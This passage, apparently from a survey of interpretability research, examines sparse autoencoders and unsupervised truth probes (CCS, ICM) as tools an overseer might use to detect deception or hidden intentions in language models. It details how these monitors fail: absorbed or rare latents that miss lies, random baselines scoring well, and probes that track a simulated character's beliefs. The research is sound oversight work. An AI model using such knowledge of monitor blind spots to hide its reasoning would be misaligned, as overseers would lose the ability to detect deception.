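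For still rarer concepts, the training data matter more than the counting window. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about five times in the 500 million tokens that Naihin and Stambler used. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that a fixed-size dictionary trained on broad data captures mainly common, generic patterns. When they trained only on medical text, their SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance. An overseer who knows which danger to look for could also train on text from the relevant domain, but would lose some of the advantage of not having to name concepts in advance.

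Reviving dead latents can also produce duplicates. Suppose an SAE has missed a concept that dominates the reconstruction error on 10% of inputs. If 100 dead latents are resampled from random inputs, about 10 of them will start with nearly the same direction. Whether training separates them depends partly on the objective. With an L1 penalty, the loss does not favour removing a copy, because one latent at strength 6 gives the same reconstruction and penalty as two copies at strengths 2 and 4. With TopK, the copy wastes one of the k places, and with JumpReLU it adds λ to the penalty. In every case the share of dead latents falls, even though the copies add no new concepts to the dictionary.

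A dictionary with no dead latents can still show *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents share a concept that one broader latent could represent. Sun and colleagues found some latents that promote tokens starting with "b" and others that promote only tokens starting with "br". If 20 latents each covered a different 5% of deception cases, an overseer who watched only one would miss the other 95%.

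In *feature absorption*, a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs where its concept is present, because a narrower latent represents the concept there instead. Suppose one latent marks words that start with "s" and another marks the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the second latent's direction can come to include the "starts with s" direction, so that it reconstructs the activation by itself. If the two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ and the number of active latents from two to one. The reconstruction is just as good, so absorption lowers the training loss. The "starts with s" latent still looks reliable on most words, and an overseer may not notice the exception. A latent that marks deception could likewise fail to activate on the kind of lie an overseer needs to catch.

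Latents can also be active but respond to a property that has little effect on the target model. In many language models, each processing step rescales an activation to a standard length before using it, so length has little effect on what the model does. An ordinary SAE's scores do depend on length. Naihin and Stambler compared ordinary SAEs with a version whose scores depend mostly on direction. Both had no dead latents and explained about 77% of the variance. Many of the latents found only in the ordinary SAE detected long activations, and were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. When they used the single best latent to recognise each of a set of labelled concepts, accuracy averaged 67% for the ordinary SAEs and 81% for the modified ones.

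## Sparse autoencoders compared with random ones

Developers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, how few latents it uses and how readable those latents are. The usual measure of reconstruction is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 0 when the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 when reconstruction is perfect. To measure readability, developers have a language model describe what passages that activate a latent have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will activate in new text. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

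An SAE that does well on all three measures may have found the concepts that the target model computes with, or something much less interesting. Researchers can check with a *null baseline*, a comparison in which they replace the tool, its input or its target with something that cannot carry the information they are looking for. If the null baseline scores nearly as well as the SAE, the SAE's score is weak evidence that it found the model's concepts.

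### SAEs trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each model, which differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and in their other weights.

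| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, keeping embeddings | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with matched mean and variance | Random, with matched mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

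For each SAE they sampled 100 latents and computed interpretability scores. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomized versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction results were broadly similar, with the randomized versions closer to the trained model than to the control. The step 0 version differed from the trained model more than the re-randomized ones did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights.

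On the 1-billion-parameter model, the latents of a badly undersized SAE also scored about the same for interpretability as those of the standard SAE. The undersized SAE had a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token, and its FVE was clearly lower.

The latents from trained and randomized models did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it stayed low because most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

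One latent from a step 0 model responds to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its strongest examples include tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well, but an overseer could learn the same thing by searching the text for the word. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

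Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss found clearer differences between trained and random models. One used single-layer language models, and the other used models trained on board games, so the result for large Pythia models may not apply to every kind of model or data.

### Why a random network has readable latents

A random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a long list,

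x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_m f_m,

where most of the z values are zero. If a network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + … + z_m(Wf_m).

The directions have changed, but the same few z values are still active. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find latents that match the original ones, even though the network has learned nothing.

In a language model, the simplest such structure is the identity of each token. Even a random embedding gives "trainers" the same vector every time the word appears, and random layers can carry that vector forward. The control removes this regularity by drawing a new vector for each occurrence of a token, and its near-chance scores are consistent with this explanation.

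Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small, random two-layer networks. They found signs that these networks can add sparse structure as well as preserve it. SAEs could reconstruct the networks' outputs with fewer active latents than one would expect from the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers do not claim to know whether adding or preserving sparse structure matters more in full-sized models.

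This supports one defence of SAEs, that an SAE trained on a random model may be faithfully describing real structure. But that structure comes from the text, so a readable latent does not show that the target model has learned to compute anything with it.

### Testing recovery with planted features

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations to compare with the latents. Researchers can instead test a tool on synthetic data with *planted truth*, meaning facts they build into the data so that they can score the tool against them.

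In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They matched each SAE to the data by giving it 3,200 latents and setting it to use about 20 at a time. They tested the TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, which encourages general concepts to appear early.

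In one version of the data, every feature was active on 1 input in 160. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so they were recoverable from the data and the other three designs failed for some other reason.

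In the more realistic version, some features were active on 1 input in 16 and others on only 1 in about 300,000. All four designs reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The range of frequencies helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much with so few correct latents. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all feature occurrences. The rarest half of the features make up only about 0.7% of occurrences, so an SAE could miss all of them with hardly any effect on its FVE.

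The simulated features occur independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* instead uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many of the features are correlated or arranged in hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal". Its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real models probably contain more features than any SAE has latents. When the researchers treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature, the best SAE design had an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained with labels.

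This test favours SAEs in one way: every feature is a direction, as SAEs assume, so their errors here cannot come from that assumption being false. The test also shows that reconstruction can improve for reasons other than better latents. A *matching pursuit* SAE chooses latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. It had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the researchers made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its latents got worse.

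The two studies ranked the designs differently. Matryoshka had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench*'s own experiments, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had the worst and TopK had the best. The two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery, so it is unclear which ranking would hold for real models. In both sets of experiments, SAEs had high FVE but poor recovery. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents had an FVE of 0.89, but the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.49.

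### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues next turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and made the SAE itself partly random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of baseline:

- In the *Frozen Decoder* baseline, the latents' decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder* baseline, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Training adjusts the encoder freely.
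- In the *Frozen Encoder* baseline, the weights that determine each latent's score are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They report that these baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 for interpretability against the trained SAEs' 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can classify text by a known concept, such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

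However, the scores come from different baselines. The table gives the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| SAE | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

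No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at causal editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but did worse at probing.

Across two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs had significantly higher FVE than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each result averages only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons does not establish that the SAEs were equally good. It is fairer to say that the frozen versions came close to the trained SAEs than that they matched them.

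The causal editing results from the other two layers are very weak evidence about either kind of SAE. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the frozen ones 0.48–0.52. One frozen SAE for Llama had failed completely, with an FVE of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485.

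### How a partly random SAE can score well

The Frozen Decoder has 73,728 random directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions, so a trained encoder can often find a combination that fits reasonably well. Drawing the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations also helped, raising the FVE from 0.43 to 0.57.

Sparsity can make random latents readable. When 160 of 73,728 latents are active, the average latent responds to only about 1 token in 460. If similar passages have similar activations, the few passages that score highest on a random direction will often have something in common. A large dictionary also improves probing results, since a researcher who picks the best of tens of thousands of latents will probably find one that correlates with the probed concept by chance.

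The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6t,

where r is the random starting direction and training can choose t to be any perpendicular direction of length 1. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

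Korznikov and colleagues argue that these SAEs cannot find real features, because the chance that a given feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is practically zero. But that calculation rules out only an exact match, and a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature could still be useful for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a reachable similarity of about 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the FVE from 0.79 to 0.69. The latents still worked surprisingly well, but they were partly learned.

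### Matching the baseline to the test

To check what each test measures, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each latent still responded to the same text but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Another version had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of latents active.

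| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, a broader probing test | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no visible effect on probing or interpretability scores, because neither test uses the decoder. The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder baselines both have trained encoders, so their good scores on these tests are not evidence that random latents are as good as learned ones. The relevant baseline for these tests is the Frozen Encoder, which scored 0.73 on five-latent probing against 0.85 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Causal editing does use the decoder, so the relevant baseline there is the Frozen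 Decoder, which scored 0.55 against 0.72 for the trained SAE.

Training makes a clear difference when measured against the right baseline, but a raw score means little on its own. A completely random SAE reached 74% on sparse probing, about two-thirds of the way from chance to the original SAE's score. A developer who saw only the 74% might reasonably think the SAE had learned something.

Chanin also checked several tests against planted features. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs that had recovered the features better, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But on some tasks nearly every SAE scored above 99%, although their recovery varied widely. Spurious correlation removal did worse. This test checks whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Chanin built a perfect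 SAE from the true features, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Benchmark scores, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE is informative. This supports the reply that a poor score on a flawed benchmark does not prove an SAE uninformative. Still, someone who wants to rely on an SAE needs positive evidence that it works, and a flawed benchmark cannot provide that.

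### Detecting concepts that people can already name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, classification. They collected 113 datasets, with labels such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They then trained classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

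An SAE cannot add information to an activation, so the researchers did not expect an advantage when data were plentiful. They thought SAEs might help in harder conditions, because a classifier that starts with meaningful concepts should need fewer examples and learn fewer accidental associations. They tested four such conditions: very few training examples, unequal class sizes, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

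To make the comparison realistic for the first two conditions, they imagined a developer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to the developer's options did not, on average, improve results on separate test data. For the other two conditions, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did no better with incorrect labels and often did worse on changed test data.

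A latent's description can be readable but misleading. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one.) When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The description omitted the fact that the latent responded mainly to the English phrase.

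Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used every token in a passage instead of only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage on 60 datasets, where SAE classifiers beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. But the figure dropped to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary classifiers a good way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent benefit had come from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

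Some results were more positive. In CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels. When three language models classified the same sentences, their majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also revealed many of the errors, so finding the problem did not require an SAE. But the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. One likely reason is that the latent was learned without labels, so wrong labels influenced it less.

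Kantamneni and colleagues caution that classification is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect set of features might offer little advantage over an ordinary classifier. Their study is strong evidence against using current SAEs as the default way to detect a known concept, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

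In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs by distinguishing the discovery of unknown concepts from work with known ones. In the tasks where SAEs have done badly, people specify a concept in advance and then detect it or make the model express it. Labels or a simple prompt are often enough for that. An SAE produces a long list of concepts without being told what to look for, so it can include some that the user failed to consider, which a classifier cannot do.

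They give the example of explaining why some news headlines attract more readers. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select latents that predict engagement, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several methods without SAEs, and human raters found the results more helpful.

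In another example, researchers used a close relative of an SAE to study the target model's own computation. After a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", they found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed its internal activity confirmed it.

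Peng and colleagues argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable latents because people can check the results afterwards. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that protest matters, they can label headlines for protest and test the hypothesis without the latent. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time but need not lead to a false conclusion. In a monitor that relies on the latent every day, the same unreliability would cause missed detections and false alarms.

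The evidence supports this defence for concepts that an SAE finds and people can check. It does not help with concepts the SAE misses, because there is nothing to check. The synthetic experiments suggest that the missed concepts will often be rare. Hidden intentions are also harder to check than headlines, because people cannot simply label them. People would need to run experiments on the target model, as in the rhyming example.

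The successful examples also don't show how much of the benefit comes from learned latents. For the headline task, Peng and colleagues describe alternatives such as prompting a language model and counting words, but not a frozen or random SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found readable latents in their frozen SAEs too, including one for future events and deadlines. Running the headline experiment with a Frozen Encoder would show whether training the latents leads to better discoveries, or whether a large collection of random ones would yield many of the same hypotheses.

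## Truth probes trained only for consistency

An overseer may want to know whether the target model represents a statement as true, even if its written answer is false. The usual method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people mislabel some statements, and for some questions nobody knows the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of the two answers to a clear yes-or-no question is true.

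### Contrast-consistent search

A program first answers each yes-or-no question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts are a *contrast pair*. The program then runs the language model on both texts and records the activation at the end of each.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could learn this instead of truth. To remove the difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then turns each normalized activation φ into a probability that the text is true,

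p = σ(θ · φ + b),

where training adjusts θ and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the "No" text. The *consistency loss* is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²,

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. But a probe that answers 0.5 to everything also achieves this, so the consistency loss alone has a degenerate optimum. Burns and colleagues exclude it by adding a *confidence loss*,

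min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

which is zero only if the probe gives one of the texts a probability of zero. Answering 0.5 to everything now costs 0.25. The best constant answer is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, while a probe that gives one text 1 and the other 0 has no loss at all. The confidence loss would not work by itself either, because a probe could minimize it by answering 0 to everything.

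The loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true", since a probe that gets every answer backwards can also reach zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, which requires labels. They also describe a way to settle the direction that, in principle, needs no labels.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. The most encouraging result for an overseer came from the model UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

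### Any yes-or-no property gives zero loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model would be consistent in the way that truth is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss permits far more than a few. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, coded as 1 or 0, and take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

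consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0,

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1.

The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions an animal.

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Animal probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is a salmon a bird? | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
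| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question. The animal probe gets the first and last questions right and the other two wrong, so it is no more accurate than a coin flip, and reversing its answers does not help. All 16 possible ways to answer the four yes-or-no questions have zero loss, but only the correct set and its exact reverse would be useful. This is non-identifiability, so adding questions would not solve it.

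A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair. Flipping its answer gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, so that both versions have the same loss. Flipping the answers to any chosen questions can then turn any probe into a probe for an arbitrary property without changing the loss.

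The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training will find it. In the example, both texts in a pair mention the same animal, so a direction that marks animals would give them the same probability, which is inconsistent. The probe needs a direction for a combination of features, such as one that is high when the text mentions an animal and ends in "Yes", or does neither. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that language models have such directions.

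### Probes that found something else

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS probes learn in practice. They used three language models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In each setting, they trained 50 probes from different random starting weights. They also applied two simpler methods to the differences between paired activations. One took the direction of greatest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA), and the other sorted the differences into two clusters.

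In one experiment, the methods had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All of them did well on Chinchilla until the researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%. PCA, clustering and many of the CCS probes had sorted the prompts by the added word instead, some of the probes perfectly.

Real data rarely contain anything so crude, so they next added to each prompt a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The sentiment could still be recovered, since logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

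A third experiment comes closer to the human simulator in the diamond example. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics, so an overseer who checked them only on those other topics would have missed the problem. PCA and clustering mostly avoided giving Alice's answers.

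The effects varied between models. On a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the probes clearly tracked Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects. They could not reproduce the company result on any of three models, and on Mistral-7B only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion. But the Mistral probes still averaged only 56% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment, so most tracked neither the sentiment nor Alice's opinion.

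It is also unclear whether the distracted probes track an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word of the text.

The consistency loss may contribute little to CCS's successes. PCA does not use consistency, yet its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would imply. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that one would expect consistency from any binary variable. It also reports that CCS does not reliably reach well-performing solutions on every dataset, which is a separate problem of training dynamics.

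### Is truth the most prominent property?

Someone who accepts the theorem can still defend CCS by arguing that training finds the most prominent property in the activations, and that this property is often truth. Burns and colleagues found that a small amount of data was often enough to find truth, and that the direction of greatest variance often matched it.

Laurito and colleagues explain why prominence matters so much. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two normalized activations along some direction. Because normalization makes both averages zero,

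Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the total when the positions have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction along which pairs differ strongly therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever the direction represents.

This defence is plausible for simple datasets, but what is prominent depends on the text and the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy improved when they added an instruction to read questions literally and avoid myths, although the facts were the same. Without labels, a developer has no principled way to choose between the prompts.

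They also discuss Burns's suggestion that a model will have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They think there will be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In *Discussion* (2023), a summary of the work, they put the chance that CCS will not directly help alignment above 95%, and the chance that other consistency-based methods will not directly help at 70%.

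Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training, because the usual normalization can let them through. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" text exceeds the "negative" text by 3 when the prompt contains "Banana" and by 1 when it contains "Shed". Normalization subtracts the average difference, 2, leaving +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. The sign then perfectly identifies which word is in the prompt, instead of which text is true.

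Their remedy, *cluster normalization*, first averages the two activations in each pair. The average keeps the effect of the added word, which both texts share, but truth should mostly cancel out because one text is true and the other false. The method then groups the pairs by these averages and normalizes each group separately. In the example, it subtracts 3 in one group and 1 in the other, which removes the distraction entirely.

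When the prompts contained random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. When they contained Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. The method did not make probes less sensitive to the wording of instructions. Laurito and colleagues say it cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

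### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding condition in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a language model can predict from one another. For examples x_i with labels y_i, the *mutual predictability* is

Σ ln P(y_i | x_i, all the other examples and their labels).

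The prompt contains the other labelled examples, and P is the probability the model then gives to the label y_i. Each label is easy to predict from the rest if they all follow one concept the model has learned, such as whether a calculation is correct, but not if the labels are random.

The score has an obvious degenerate optimum, which is to give every item the same label. After a hundred examples marked "True", a language model will confidently predict "True" for the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore add logical constraints and maximize

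α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

with α usually between 20 and 50. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely.
3. If two labels contradict each other, replace them with the consistent combination that scores best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. Otherwise, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

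The third step matters because the penalty can be too weak by itself. Suppose 100 claims form 50 contradictory pairs. If every claim is labelled "True", the model might give each label a probability of 0.99, for a mutual predictability of −1.0. With the correct labels, the probabilities might be 0.8, for a total of −22.3. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, so the uniform labelling has a penalty of 100. With α = 50, it still scores about −150, higher than the correct labelling's score of about −1,116. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so the search repairs them directly.

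For maths problems and factual questions, the constraint is that two different answers cannot both be true. As stated, this still allows a program to label everything "False". For comparisons between two chatbot responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must have opposite labels, so a program cannot label everything "True" or everything "False". Without the constraints, the search almost always ended with the same label for every claim on the chatbot comparisons. On TruthfulQA it rarely did, and accuracy was only moderately worse.

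Rules unrelated to truth can also satisfy the constraints. For example, the rule "the longer answer is correct" never labels two answers of different lengths as both correct, and a language model could easily learn it from examples.

The results were still much better than those of CCS. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Except in the CCS column, the figures are for Llama models that the researchers fine-tuned on each set of labels. Gold labels are the benchmark's reference answers, and human labels come from ordinary annotators.

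| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

On the last task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability in the model that human labels would not have taught it. Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic model scored the assistants, so this comparison depends on that model's judgement.

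They also built a task that the method should fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one did. ICM did no better than guessing, because the language model had no existing association between "better" and the sun, and the score does not depend on what the user wants. The failure is unsurprising, but it shows the method's limit. ICM can recover a concept only if that concept is already a natural way for the model to do the task.

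### Coherence as regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the language model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

In their example, a model gives a 30% probability to a person using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It divides the other 70% equally among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is then more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), as is ketchup on fries. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, with a log probability of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

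ICM's score is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. For example, suppose a model gives 99.9% to one set of answers and 0.1% to a conspiracy theory that contradicts each of them. Within either set, each answer follows with certainty from the rest, so both sets have a mutual predictability of 0, the best possible value. Coherence is about 0 for the first set and −10 for the second, so it clearly favours the first.

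Qiu and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that coherence could lead to a consistent falsehood. They argue that because the model has learned from a vast amount of text, most false systems of belief start out much less coherent. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the best answers. The argument is less reassuring about falsehoods that are common in the training text, or about a model that represents human beliefs more prominently than its own.

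Their main theorem concerns a developer who has some labels and also penalizes answers with low coherence, a form of *regularization*. Among such penalties, the one based on the closest available approximation to the real data maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is that approximation for language tasks.

A related bound in the paper shows how much the guarantee depends on labels. Let B be the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers under the model, which is their coherence with the sign reversed. With N labels, and with probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least

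1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

If B is 100 and δ is 0.05, then 500 labels guarantee only 9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Guaranteeing 80% accuracy takes about 10,000 labels. The paper acknowledges that maximizing a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and it offers only a conjecture about why optimizing coherence without labels should work.

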